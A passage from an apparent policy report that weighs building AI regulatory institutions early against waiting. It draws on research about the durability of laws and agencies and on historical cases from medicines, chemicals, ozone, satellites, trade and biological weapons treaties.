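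Bargaining over degree also weakens the pattern. Freitas-Groff found that policies that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, and he saw something similar with taxes. Voters in a referendum can only choose yes or no, but legislators can raise a threshold or halve a penalty until enough of them agree. Someone who blocks a federal AI bill might therefore get a milder law a few years later. That should worry people holding out for a stronger bill more than supporters of waiting, who may prefer the milder law anyway.

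Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, studied 1,640 votes that American towns and cities held between 1988 and 2012 on paying to preserve open land. Over the next five years, municipalities that narrowly rejected a proposal held about 0.47 more referendums than those that narrowly approved one, and passed about 0.28 more. Gill and colleagues take these differences to mean that nearly half the municipalities tried again after a narrow defeat and over a quarter eventually succeeded. Second attempts succeeded about half the time.

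That is encouraging for people who hold out, since defeat was often temporary and campaigners didn't have to wait decades. But on average, places that failed at first never caught up in funding with places that passed at first. Municipalities that failed also asked for about 40% less money per person the next time than those that passed, although this gap was smaller among close votes. Gill and colleagues found no consistent strategy behind the revisions, but voters seemed to respond well to them.

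A town that rejects a bond to buy farmland can easily vote on it again the next November, while a legislature that rejects a new regulator has to rebuild a coalition, possibly with different members and a different governor. The evidence on referendums therefore probably overstates how easy it would be to retry creating an AI agency. Both studies also start from a proposal that was ready to pass and narrowly lost, and a government that decides to wait may not have one.

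### How often American laws and agencies change or end

Lewis (2002) found that 62% of the federal agencies created since 1946 no longer existed by 1997. Changes of political control were one of the main causes. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, for instance, they abolished the Bureau of Mines, one of three Interior Department science agencies they had promised to close. People often say that government programmes last for ever because they remember Social Security and forget the programmes that ended.

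An agency that one party builds is in danger when the other takes over, as Watney warned about AI institutions. But an agency's work can continue after the agency itself ends. A count of terminated agencies would include NASA's predecessor, although NASA absorbed it and most people would call that a reform.

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, studied federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that, contrary to a common belief, the risk of termination doesn't simply decline with age. They argue that politicians have to learn what an agency does before they decide to end it, so a new agency may be fairly safe at first. Their theory also predicts that if ending agencies costs money, politicians are least likely to do it when the deficit is high.

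Research suggests that federal programmes, as opposed to agencies, are most at risk in their first decade. In an interview for the Niskanen Center, a think tank, the political scientist Eric Patashnik described a 2010 study by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell. He said a programme has a 4% to 5% chance of "mutating or dying" in each of its first ten years, which adds up to between a third and two-fifths of programmes over the decade. UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* explains that programmes then become increasingly immune to change, partly because interest groups and officials have had time to build them up and protect them. After the 2010 elections, Howell expected Republican spending cuts to fall mostly on programmes from President Obama's first two years.

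This fits Coate and Morris better than Freitas-Groff's results do, perhaps because a spending programme has staff and recipients while many state policies have neither. An AI regulator would have staff, and an industry of auditors and compliance officers around it. If it followed the pattern for programmes, it would be easiest to correct in its first decade, but also easiest for opponents to damage. Ten years is a long time in AI, but the finding suggests that the law would be harder to fix by the 2040s.

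### What Congress does to its own laws

Jordan Ragusa and Nate Birkhead compiled a list of major repeals that Congress passed between 1877 and 2012, using old newspapers and reference books because no official list existed. Ragusa writes in LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015) that repeals are most likely when the majority party is united and has recently returned from a long time in the minority. The two conditions strengthen each other. In their model, a one-standard-deviation rise in the majority party's unity raised the chance of repeal by 208% when Republicans regained both chambers in 1995, but made no difference for a party that had controlled both chambers for a decade.

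Repeal was less likely the further apart the House and the Senate were, as the veto-player example would suggest. But Ragusa and Birkhead think that repeal and creation have different causes, and that party strength matters more for repeal. If so, a legislature might be able to pass a law in conditions where it couldn't repeal one, or the reverse, and the difficulty of one is a poor guide to the difficulty of the other.

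Repeal isn't the same as weakening, either, since whether a repeal is an improvement depends on the law being repealed. Their list includes the repeal of the Chinese Exclusion Acts in the 1940s, which few people now regret, and the repeal of Glass-Steagall, which had separated commercial from investment banking.

Even a united party with years to prepare can fail to repeal a law. *Congress in Reverse* (2020), Ragusa and Birkhead's book on repeals, tries to explain why the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, largely survived. Republicans held more than fifty symbolic votes against it and won both chambers of Congress and the presidency, but in 2017 they failed to repeal most of it.

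Mayhew and Yan (2025), in *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, treat that fight as one of three great American repeal campaigns since 1900. The campaign against Prohibition succeeded in 1933. The campaign against a clause of the Taft–Hartley Act that lets states restrict union contracts has failed for more than 75 years, although the Democrats called for changing or repealing the act in nine party platforms. Mayhew and Yan conclude that an act of Congress "can be just a first draft", because states, voters and later Congresses go on fighting over it. In the labour case, most of the later changes happened in the states, 26 of which had adopted such restrictions by 2023, while the federal clause stayed the same. A federal AI law that leaves room for the states could develop the same way, which is another reason a pre-emption clause matters.

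Politics at the time of enactment also affects whether a law is later amended, and amendment is closer to reform than repeal is. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied why later Congresses amend some major laws soon after passage and leave others alone. Laws written by diverse coalitions were less durable than those written by strong, unified coalitions, which could protect their policies against later change. The chance of amendment also depended on divided government and disagreement between the House and the Senate at the time of enactment, and on later political conditions and court decisions.

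Any AI law that the new Congress and President Trump agree on would come from a diverse coalition, so by this finding, later Congresses would be fairly likely to amend it. Maltzman and Shipan's measure of durability covers changes in both directions, so the amendments could suit a reformer or a company that wanted the law weakened.

*The roots of legislative durability* (Whyman, 2016) seems to point the other way. Michelle Whyman traced all 268,935 provisions of federal law that Congress passed between 1789 and 2012, and argues that compromise, deliberation and varied sources of information produce the most durable law. The longest-lived provisions went through lengthy deliberation, normally in several committees, and came to a vote before the last moments of a session. Part of the difference may come from what is counted, since a later Congress can amend an act heavily by adding sections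 while leaving every old provision in place.

Whyman's results are relevant to how to pass a first AI law as well as whether to pass one. A bill that Congress hurries through in December 2026, as Representative Obernolte hoped to do with his, would lack several of the features she associates with lasting provisions. That might not matter to someone who expects to rewrite the rules anyway, but it would matter a great deal for the parts that a builder wants to keep, such as the legal basis for CAISI.

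### Building beside an old institution

Charlotte Stix, writing specifically about AI institutions in *Foundations for the Future* (2021), came close to reversing the premise that existing institutions are easier to change. She warned that new institutions are difficult to change once governments have established them, and that large international ones adapt poorly to changing concerns. She thought it might be quicker, cheaper and more effective to build an institution designed for its purpose than to spend time, effort and political goodwill restructuring an existing one. She cited Karen Alter and Kal Raustiala's suggestion that adding a new institution can sometimes be easier than changing or dismantling an old one.

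Stix bases these judgements on other scholars' work and doesn't measure how hard it is to change an institution or create one. They still show a weakness in the usual comparison. Keohane thought governments would modify an unsatisfactory regime before starting over because founding a new one is so difficult. But changing a treaty may need every member's consent, while a new treaty needs only the governments that want it. If a hundred countries belong to an AI treaty that can be amended only unanimously, and ten want stricter rules, those ten could probably sign their own agreement sooner than they could persuade the other ninety. Keohane's argument is stronger when the unhappy members need the others to take part.

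Within a country, the difference in difficulty is smaller, because creating a second agency by statute takes the same votes as reforming the first. A new agency may still be easier to pass, since nobody loses a job or a budget. Legislators who couldn't repair a weak AI regulator could set up another body beside it, which makes it less harmful to get the first one wrong, and also less harmful to have waited. But the old body would still exist, so companies might have to deal with two sets of rules, or might choose the more lenient regulator where the law allowed it.

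Stix argues that early institutions will either constrain or catalyse later AI governance, and that deciding against an institution has lasting effects too. She does not conclude that governments should wait, but asks them to think carefully about an institution's purpose, members and capacity before they build it. She adds that when unexpected changes happen, governments often draw on existing institutions and laws because that is faster than developing new ones. An imperfect AI agency could therefore be valuable even if nobody ever managed to reform it, provided that its staff could do something useful in an emergency.

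### Creating, keeping or improving

Sorting this work by what it measures shows how little of it tests the premise directly.

| Work | What it counts or explains | Creating, keeping or improving? |
|---|---|---|
| Keohane | Why regimes outlast the conditions that produced them | Creating and keeping |
| Jupille and colleagues | The order in which governments try their options | Creating and changing, for better or worse |
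| Coate and Morris | Why beneficiaries defend a policy they have adapted to | Keeping |
| Fernandez and Rodrik | Why voters reject a reform they would later keep | Creating and keeping |
| Freitas-Groff | Whether some version of a policy is in force decades after a close vote | Creating and keeping |
| Gill and colleagues | New attempts after a narrow defeat | Creating |
| Lewis; Carpenter and Lewis | Terminations of agencies | Keeping |
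| Berry, Burden and Howell | Programmes that change or end | Keeping, with changes of every kind mixed in |
| Ragusa and Birkhead | Major repeals | Keeping |
| Mayhew and Yan | Long fights over three major laws | Keeping, and changing in either direction |
| Maltzman and Shipan | Amendments to major laws | Changing, whether stronger or weaker |
| Whyman | How long individual provisions last | Keeping |
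| Stix | Whether to build or adapt AI institutions | Creating and changing, without measurements |

Only Maltzman and Shipan deal systematically with amendments, and their results don't distinguish good amendments from bad ones. There is strong evidence that adopted policies tend to last, at least once they get through their first years. There is also good evidence that missing a chance to adopt a policy can have very long-lasting effects, though it comes from close votes and not from governments that chose to wait. Neither finding shows that an existing institution is easier to improve than a new one is to create.

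In the two-period example, the referendum studies give some evidence about c, the chance of creating an institution later, since a policy that narrowly fails has a fair chance of returning within a few years and less than an even chance of being in force a century later. They give almost no evidence about r, the chance of reforming an existing institution, because the example counts a flawed law that stays in force unchanged as a failure of reform. Veto players and sunk investments could make r lower than c, while experience with a narrow first law could make it higher.

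A fair test would follow many subjects on which some governments passed a flawed law and others passed nothing, and compare how long each group took to get good rules. The hard part would be judging whether each later change improved the rules, because researchers would have to know what a good rule on chemicals or medicines looked like at the time. That requires detailed histories of particular laws.

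## Have flawed first versions been improved? Cases from trade, chemicals, medicines and arms control

Governments have had decades to repair the first American laws on medicines and industrial chemicals, and the first treaties on ozone, satellites, trade and biological weapons. Four of the six improved substantially. The chemicals law went without an overhaul for 40 years, and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no way to check whether its members obey it. These are famous cases with contrasting outcomes, so they are better evidence of how reform happens than of how often.

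### Medicines

Congress passed its first general medicines law, the Pure Food and Drugs Act, in 1906, after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* had drawn attention to filthy meat-packing plants. According to Meadows (2006), in *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*, the act required medicines to meet standards of strength and purity, but makers didn't have to tell the government anything before selling them. To get a medicine off the market, officials had to prove that its label was false.

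The Supreme Court soon narrowed the act further. Officials had seized a worthless product called Johnson's Mild Combination Treatment for Cancer, and the court held that the act didn't cover false claims about what a medicine could cure. In 1912 Congress banned such claims, but only if the seller intended to defraud the buyer, which was hard to prove. Lee Barlett, a former shirt salesman, sold an extract of horsetail weed as a treatment for diabetes. The government showed the jury death certificates of diabetics who had taken it, but Barlett still won.

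By 1933 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforced the act, wanted to replace it completely. Its staff collected products that the act allowed, including a radium tonic and an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman, for an exhibit that a reporter called the American Chamber of Horrors. But the new bill stalled in Congress for five years, according to the FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's official history. In 1937, a Tennessee company dissolved a new drug in a chemical relative of antifreeze and sold the mixture without testing it. The mixture killed 107 people, many of them children. The following year, Congress passed an act that required companies to show that a new medicine was safe before they sold it.

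The 1938 act had defects too. It required no proof that a medicine worked, and if the FDA didn't act on an application in time, the company could start selling. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept the sleeping pill thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly telling its distributor that the application was incomplete. The drug had caused severe malformations in thousands of babies in Europe. When newspapers reported her work in 1962, Senator Estes Kefauver had already held hearings on drug prices and the weak evidence for many drugs. Within months Congress required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness and made companies wait for the FDA's approval. Four years later, to apply the reform to older products, the FDA commissioned a review of 4,000 medicines that it had approved on safety alone since 1938.

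One important reason this history supports building early is that the staff of the flawed institution did much of the work of reforming it. They documented the gaps in the 1906 act, and Kelsey could delay thalidomide only because the 1938 act made companies apply to her agency. Congress might have responded to the poisonings without an FDA, but it would have known less about what to put in the law.

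But the main defect of the 1906 act lasted 32 years, and the FDA spent the last five asking Congress to fix it. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) notes that scholars commonly say new regulation follows tragedies. Here the tragedies seem to have persuaded Congress to act, while most of the content came from earlier work. Thalidomide was a scandal about safety, yet the biggest change in 1962 concerned effectiveness, which Kefauver's witnesses had been discussing for years.

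### Industrial chemicals

Like the medicines laws, the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 was an ordinary statute for an agency to apply. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to review new chemicals before companies could sell them, but tens of thousands of chemicals already on sale could stay there without any safety testing. The EPA could restrict an existing chemical only if it posed an "unreasonable risk", which the act did not define.

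GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2013) reports that the EPA often needed companies' data to show that a chemical was dangerous, but had to show that the chemical posed certain risks before it could demand the data. The EPA issued rules restricting only five existing chemicals or classes of chemicals.

The act worked best where Congress had been specific. It told the EPA to deal with PCBs, a group of toxic industrial oils, and the agency banned them in 1979. Efforts on asbestos and acrylamide, which relied on the agency's general power to regulate dangerous chemicals, dragged on with little result, according to the American Bar Association's *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished* (2026). This counts against accepting a law with weak content because it grants broad powers.

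The EPA treated asbestos as a test case. It announced its plans in 1979 and banned almost all uses in 1989, but a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, struck down the ban in 1991. The judges found that the EPA had not put a value on many of the health benefits and had not properly considered milder measures. The agency gave up trying to ban existing chemicals under that part of the act.

Congress responded to a court defeat over medicines within about a year in 1912. It did so again after a court overturned an FDA rule on testing drugs in children, and the agency had clear authority by 2003. After the asbestos ruling, Congress took 25 years to respond. It had been told of the act's problems. At Senate committee hearings in 1994, a member of the House called the act the EPA's "biggest underachiever", and auditors repeatedly suggested changes. But the act also had satisfied defenders.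 According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2009), many in the regulated industries believed that it worked as intended and praised it as a check on over-regulation.

State laws eventually persuaded the chemical industry to support one federal standard, and it pressed Republicans in Congress to provide it. By the 2010s states had more than 1,100 laws on chemical hazards, including bans on flame retardants. Manufacturers can't easily make a different product for each state, so when Maine banned the plastic ingredient BPA from some children's goods, the toymaker Hasbro removed it from its whole range. In the 2016 deal, Democrats got a rule that the EPA must ignore costs when it decides whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, though it may consider them when choosing how to respond. In return, states may not restrict a chemical if the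 EPA finds that it poses no unreasonable risk.

If Congress had broadly pre-empted state chemical laws in 1976, the industry would have had little reason to bargain 40 years later. This is further evidence that a pre-emption clause can make a weak federal law harder to improve, in addition to any protection it removes immediately.

Rothschild (2023), in *Unreasonable Risk*, argues that the Democrats also misunderstood what had gone wrong when they blamed the failure of the asbestos ban on the duty to weigh costs. She concludes from internal EPA records, some newly released, that the agency could have justified the ban on cost-benefit grounds alone if it had counted the benefits fully. Its analysts ignored risks to the general population, left out known illnesses and assumed that protective equipment would reduce workers' exposure. Much of the ten-year delay came from the White House budget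 office, which the asbestos industry had lobbied and which wanted another agency to handle the problem.

She argues that Congress fixed some defects, such as the trial-like procedure for making rules, but left the EPA free to define risks too narrowly. She says officials used that freedom during Trump's first term to find several chemicals safe enough, and that these findings could also stop states from restricting the chemicals. So the overdue reform may have weakened some protections. Her argument is hard to test fully, because the EPA never tried again with a better analysis, and officials at the time thought the court had set an impossible standard.

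The reformed act has still achieved something. In March 2024 the EPA issued a new rule against chrysotile asbestos, 35 years after its first attempt. Companies challenged the rule in the Fifth Circuit, the court that had struck down the original ban, and the case was still pending when Latham & Watkins wrote *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition*. Two draft bills to renew the EPA's power to collect fees also proposed significant changes to other parts of the act, but neither had been introduced by June 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026). The firm also reported that the EPA hadn't ordered a company to test a chemical under the act since October 2024.

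### Ozone

Governments improved the ozone treaties much faster. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed its members to cooperate on research but didn't limit any chemical. Two months later, British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning sharply each spring. The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987, with binding limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and aerosols, and on a few related chemicals. It originally required each country to cut its use of CFCs to half the 1986 level by the end of the 1990s. Scientists soon concluded that this cut was far too small.

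The treaty had a procedure called adjustment for tightening its limits:

1. Expert panels assess the science, the available technology and the costs.
2. A proposal for new limits goes to every member at least six months before a meeting.
3. Members try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide.
4. The decision binds every member, including those who voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the treaty's depositary formally notifies them.

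A change to a treaty ordinarily binds only the countries that ratify (formally accept) it, often after a vote in their legislatures. An adjustment does not need ratification. Members adopted the first ones, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), in London on 29 June 1990. These adjustments took effect on 7 March 1991 and replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992, members brought the deadline forward to 1996 for developed countries.

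The procedure covers only chemicals already on the treaty's list. To add another, members need an amendment, which countries must ratify. Members also adopted an amendment in London that added more chemicals. It took more than two years to come into force, and then applied only to the countries that had ratified it.

A later adjustment changed only a number. Developed countries could use HCFCs, a less harmful substitute for CFCs, up to a cap equal to their HCFC use in 1989 plus 3.1% of their CFC use in that year. In 1995, members lowered the 3.1% to 2.8%, as *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records. For a country that used 1,000 units of CFCs and 20 of HCFCs in 1989, the cap fell from 51 units to 48. Under the adjustable law in this report's opening example, an agency has to make this kind of change, but here the countries subject to the limits made it themselves.

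Members also had to fix the voting rule. At first, the two-thirds majority had to include countries responsible for at least half of all consumption, so a few large consumers could block a change. The 1990 amendment replaced that condition with separate majorities among developing countries and among all other countries, according to the treaty texts published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme. This gave developing countries a veto as a group, which probably made it easier for them to join.

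The procedure explains why the limits changed so quickly, but not why they became stricter. The 1987 treaty also let a two-thirds majority cancel the second half of the planned CFC cuts. Members tightened the limits instead, partly because the scientific findings became more worrying and partly because the biggest manufacturers expected to sell the replacements. DuPont, the largest of them, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Without substitutes, members might have used the same procedure to delay the cuts. The ozone layer should recover around the middle of this century.

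### Satellites

In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat to own and run a worldwide system of communications satellites. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) describes its first terms, which strongly favoured the Americans. The United States had 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. Comsat, a private company that the American government had set up, managed the satellites. The most important decisions needed another 12.5% of the votes on top of the American share, which in practice meant some European support.

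The Europeans accepted this because the agreement was only interim. A committee had to recommend permanent terms by 1 January 1969, and the United States then had to call a conference open to every member. Both sides expected the American lead in technology to shrink by then, which would strengthen the Europeans' position. The permanent agreement opened for signature on 20 August 1971, seven years after the interim one, and took effect in February 1973. It capped the American share of the votes at 40%, transferred management to Intelsat itself and created a procedure for approving regional satellite systems.

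No crisis forced the change, and the strongest member gave up power. This is the clearest case of a planned second version. But the deadline applied only to starting the negotiations, and the interim terms stayed in force for another four years. MacAskill and Hadshar also report that American officials had wanted the interim period to last as long as possible.

They think similar interim terms could work for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. A few allies could reach agreement quickly and leave their hardest disagreements for later. Intelsat went from an American statute in 1962 to a signed international agreement in two years. If votes were proportional to usage and important decisions required larger majorities, the United States could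 remain in control while its allies had real influence.

MacAskill and Hadshar also list differences between Intelsat and an AGI project. AGI would matter more to the military, and companies rather than governments are developing it. The United States depends on allies for AI chips and the machines that make them, so allies would have more bargaining power than they had in 1964. That could make the agreement fairer but the negotiation slower. If the United States expected its lead to grow, it would also have less reason to promise to give up control. They don't claim that an international AGI project is desirable, only that Intelsat is a promising model if governments want one. A later proposal, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, draws heavily on Intelsat and is meant to avoid locking in major decisions.

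The example is less reassuring about an institution's early decisions than about its structure. The United States gave up later influence because it expected the early decisions to matter most, especially the choice of satellite. It got the high-orbit satellites it wanted, which could serve poor countries with cheaper ground stations, and they were already in place when the voting rules changed. If an AI project's first decisions were about which systems to build, a fairer vote nine years later might come too late to change them.

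### Trade

GATT, the postwar trade agreement, was also meant to be temporary. Twenty-three countries signed it in 1947 to start cutting tariffs while they finished the charter of a more ambitious body, the International Trade Organization (ITO). The charter also covered employment, cartels, commodity agreements and foreign investment. Governments signed it in Havana in 1948, but Congress never approved it, and in 1950 President Truman stopped seeking its approval. GATT needed no vote in Congress because Truman could join it under an existing law on tariffs.

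GATT had serious defects. It applied only provisionally, let members keep older laws that conflicted with many of its rules, and had no proper organisation behind it. A country that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling. Members improved it in eight rounds of negotiation, mostly by cutting tariffs. They later added agreements on other trade barriers, but only some countries signed them.

The last of these rounds created the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995. It is a permanent organisation that covers services and intellectual property, and its dispute rulings are binding unless every member, including the winner, votes to reject them. Jupille and colleagues call their chapter on this history "Building Theseus' ship", after the ship whose owners replaced its planks one by one.

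Formally, though, the WTO was created by a new treaty. The United States and the European Community withdrew from the old GATT, so a country that rejected the new package would have lost its trading rights with the two largest markets. The reform depended on their market power at least as much as on GATT's rules for amendment. It also proved fragile. The United States blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals court, which became unable to hear new cases in December 2019. A losing country can now avoid a binding ruling, much as it could under GATT, by appealing to a court that can't hear the case.

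The trade case is the strongest evidence against waiting for a more ambitious agreement, because the ITO charter failed and the more modest GATT grew into something closer to it. But governments were pursuing both at once, and GATT may have made the ITO easier to abandon, since American exporters were already getting lower tariffs without it. The WTO was created 47 years after GATT, so even this success is a poor model for a technology that changes in months.

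### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons. It has no system for verifying that members comply. A member that suspects another of cheating can consult that country or complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia and the other permanent members have vetoes. The Soviet Union signed the convention but ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax broke out near one of its illegal facilities, and the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

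Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have met roughly every five years to review it, and they used the early meetings to add voluntary declarations of certain biological work. In 1991 the United States blocked talks on binding measures because it believed no international inspectorate could verify compliance. The Clinton administration thought even imperfect inspections would deter some cheating, and in 1994 the members agreed to negotiate a binding protocol.

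Those talks collapsed on 25 July 2001. More than 50 of the roughly 55 participating governments had just supported using the chairman's draft as the basis for an agreement. Then the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that his government would not accept the draft "even with changes", Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. Mahley said inspections would put companies' secrets and American biodefence work at risk and would have almost no chance of finding anything useful in countries that cheated. Secretary of State Colin Powell thought the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion, but Elisa Harris, who had coordinated Clinton's policy on biological weapons, said it would have embraced the protocol.

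Ward (2004) argues in *The BWC Protocol* that the talks would have failed even without the Americans' announcement. The 1994 mandate had to satisfy everyone, so its aims conflicted. Russia wanted lists of agents and permitted quantities, with any facility below the limits presumed innocent. Ward suspects that this was meant to protect an illegal programme. Iran and others wanted to dismantle export controls. Some developing countries wanted technical assistance visits to take priority over random inspections, which could have meant no random inspections in some years. Because the talks ran by consensus, each of these governments could hold up the protocol until it got what it wanted.

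If Ward is right, the procedure that blocked improvements also protected the treaty, because a majority vote might have produced inspections but might also have written Russia's safe quantities into the text. His account is one-sided because it assumes the worst of almost every non-Western proposal, and the near-unanimous support for the chairman's draft suggests that many governments were ready to compromise. Even so, it gives reason for caution about reopening a treaty whose members include suspected violators.

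Members are trying again to strengthen the convention. A working group was due to finish its report in December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. After its August session it had five negotiating days left, and export controls were still among the most contested subjects, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). In *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*, Dando and Whitby (2025) look back at the 1994–2001 talks and judge that two decades have been wasted.

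### What separates the successes from the failures

| First version | Main defect | How governments could change it | Main repair | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines act, 1906 | No safety check before sale | New act of Congress | 1938, after 32 years, and again in 1962 | Poisonings, then thalidomide |
| Chemicals act, 1976 | Old chemicals exempt unless the EPA proved a risk | New act of Congress | 2016, after 40 years | State laws that industry wanted to replace |
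| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | CFC use cut only by half | Binding vote on listed chemicals | 1990, after 3 years | Worse science and new substitutes |
| Intelsat, 1964 | American control | Duty to negotiate permanent terms | 1973, after 9 years | The promise in the first agreement |
| GATT, 1947 | No organisation, and losers could block rulings | Amendment or a new treaty | 1995, after 47 years | American and European trade interests |
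| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No verification | Consensus among members | None after 54 years | |

Only the ozone and satellite agreements had their main defects fixed within a decade, and their founders had written the next step into the first version. An institution's form seems to matter most for how quickly it improves. It doesn't explain why medicines regulation did better than chemicals regulation, because Congress could amend both laws in the same way. Scheduling reviews isn't enough either, since members of the Biological Weapons Convention meet regularly and any one of them can still block a binding change.

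Crises twice helped to strengthen the regulation of medicines. But asbestos kills more than 40,000 Americans a year, by the estimate Rothschild cites, and those deaths never created a moment when Congress had to act, because they happen decades after exposure and look like ordinary cancers. Even a sudden attack may not lead to stronger rules. In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. A few weeks later, at the Biological Weapons Convention's review conference, only the American delegation called for a formal end to the negotiating group, according to the Arms Control Association. The delegation said the proposed remedy was useless, whereas in 1938 most people agreed that testing the medicine would have saved lives.

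Cheap substitutes made the ozone limits much easier to tighten. They can't be the whole explanation, because about 70 countries banned asbestos while the United States did not. Whether manufacturers can sell the substitute may matter more than whether one exists. CFC producers could sell the replacement, but many asbestos companies presumably could not.

The interests of the strongest party are the explanation that best fits the cases. The United States wanted stricter ozone limits and a stronger WTO, had promised to renegotiate Intelsat, and opposed the biological weapons protocol. The American chemical industry defended TSCA until state laws made the old arrangement expensive. Medicines are the exception, because public anger overcame the opposition. This explanation is nearly circular, because one can always find afterwards that somebody powerful wanted whatever happened. But it is more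 useful for predicting reform if one asks in advance whether the strongest party has made a binding promise, stands to profit from the change, or is losing money under the current rules.

Six cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, especially when several occur together. The ozone treaty, for example, had a good procedure, alarming science, available substitutes and American support. We also can't know what would have happened without the first versions. If Congress had passed nothing in 1906, the poisonings of 1937 might still have led to the same medicines law, or there might have been no FDA to investigate them and the deaths might have continued.

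Chemical weapons are a rough example of holding out for a stronger agreement. In the late 1960s, diplomats were discussing chemical and biological weapons together, but separated them because a ban on biological weapons seemed easier to agree. They got a weak treaty on biological weapons in 1972 and kept negotiating on chemical weapons for another two decades. The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force from 1997, has compulsory declarations, routine inspections and a permanent organisation to carry them out. On verification, waiting produced a better result than building early and hoping to improve the treaty later.

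Waiting for a chemical weapons treaty had a downside, because Iraq used such weapons against Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians in the 1980s, before one was agreed. A ban on chemical weapons is also easier to verify than a ban on biological weapons, because an army needs chemical weapons in tonnes, while a small laboratory can grow a dangerous pathogen and then destroy the evidence. So if governments had held out for inspectors in the biological treaty in 1972, they might still have failed to get them, and might have ended up with no treaty at all.

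## Which design features make later improvement possible

The founders of Intelsat and the Montreal Protocol included plans for the next round of changes in their first agreements, and legislators drafting an AI law could do something similar. They could let an agency update definitions, require companies to supply information, fund expert staff, schedule reviews, write rules that take effect only after a trigger, or join a treaty that a majority can amend. A sound institution would have some combination of these features. All have drawbacks, and most can help people who want to weaken an institution as well as those who want to improve it.

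### What founders have to decide

Stix groups the founders' choices into purpose, geography and capacity. An AI institution's purpose could be to coordinate other bodies' work, analyse the technology, develop new measures, or investigate whether companies and governments follow the rules. Its purpose affects how much it learns about flaws in the rules. An investigator with a legal right to internal documents will find out more than one that relies on what companies publish. Stix points out that a body that both writes rules and investigates compliance knows what each rule was supposed to achieve. However, it might also be reluctant to admit that it wrote a bad one.

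Geography covers which countries belong and where the rules apply. A body with many members needs more time to reach a common understanding before it can act, and more governments can object to a proposed change. A small group of like-minded countries can move faster, but Stix warns that it may overlook other countries' concerns and that outsiders may feel forced to join on terms that don't suit them.

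Capacity means staff and equipment. Stix thinks an AI institution should have some technical facilities of its own, such as computing power and the means to run tests. Otherwise, companies may become the government's only source of information about what the technology can do and could use that position to shape the rules. Outside experts can help, but the institution still needs staff who know what to ask them.

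### Power to update definitions

Delegation lets an agency revise a definition without a new statute, as in the adjustable law of the opening example. Winter and Bullock also suggest "management-based" rules, under which companies must reduce risks but can mostly choose how. Such rules should go out of date more slowly, but officials must be able to judge whether a company's methods are good enough.

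Delegation reduces democratic control. American agencies normally must publish a proposed rule and consider public comments. Congress could let an AI agency skip this step to save time, but the public would lose one way to influence the rule. The Supreme Court has also recently limited how much rule-making power Congress can hand over. Winter and Bullock accept some loss of democratic control because the technology matters so much, but would keep the delegated powers narrow.

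Narrow powers may not be enough, though, if companies reorganise to avoid a rule. Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that developers will respond to fixed risk categories by splitting systems into parts, relabelling them or passing the risk on to their customers. The paper offers no data on how often this happens, but companies have an obvious motive. To keep up, an agency would need the power to redraw the categories as well as to update a number in a rule, which is a much bigger power to grant.

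One compromise is to separate proposing changes from adopting them. Stix imagines a European AI agency that would watch technical developments and propose new kinds of high-risk system for the EU's law to cover. The agency would supply the expertise, while bodies that answer to voters more directly could keep the final decision. The drawback is delay, since another body would still have to act on the proposals.

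### Information, staff and reviews

Reporting channels can be of little use to reformers if legislators design them only to enforce the current rules. EU law generally protects employees who report violations of EU law, including, since August 2026, violations of the AI Act. It generally doesn't protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 covers disclosures about catastrophic risks, but only by employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing those risks, so it might not protect an engineer who came across a danger while doing other work.

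Reports of dangers that break no law are especially useful to reformers, because they show what the law has missed. Winter and Bullock point out that American railway workers already have broader protection, which covers reports of any hazardous safety or security condition. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced, would protect people who report "substantial and specific" dangers from AI to the government. Winter and Bullock expect it to cost companies little beyond the occasional frivolous lawsuit from a former employee.

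An AI agency would need staff who can understand the reports and document gaps in the law. The FDA's staff documented the gaps in the 1906 medicines act long before Congress filled them. Under both Conservative and Labour prime ministers, Britain has made hiring researchers from leading AI companies an official measure of its AI Security Institute's performance. Such researchers know which rules would be easy to evade. They may also sympathise with their former employers or hope to work for them again, which is one way a regulator can be captured and come to serve the industry it regulates.

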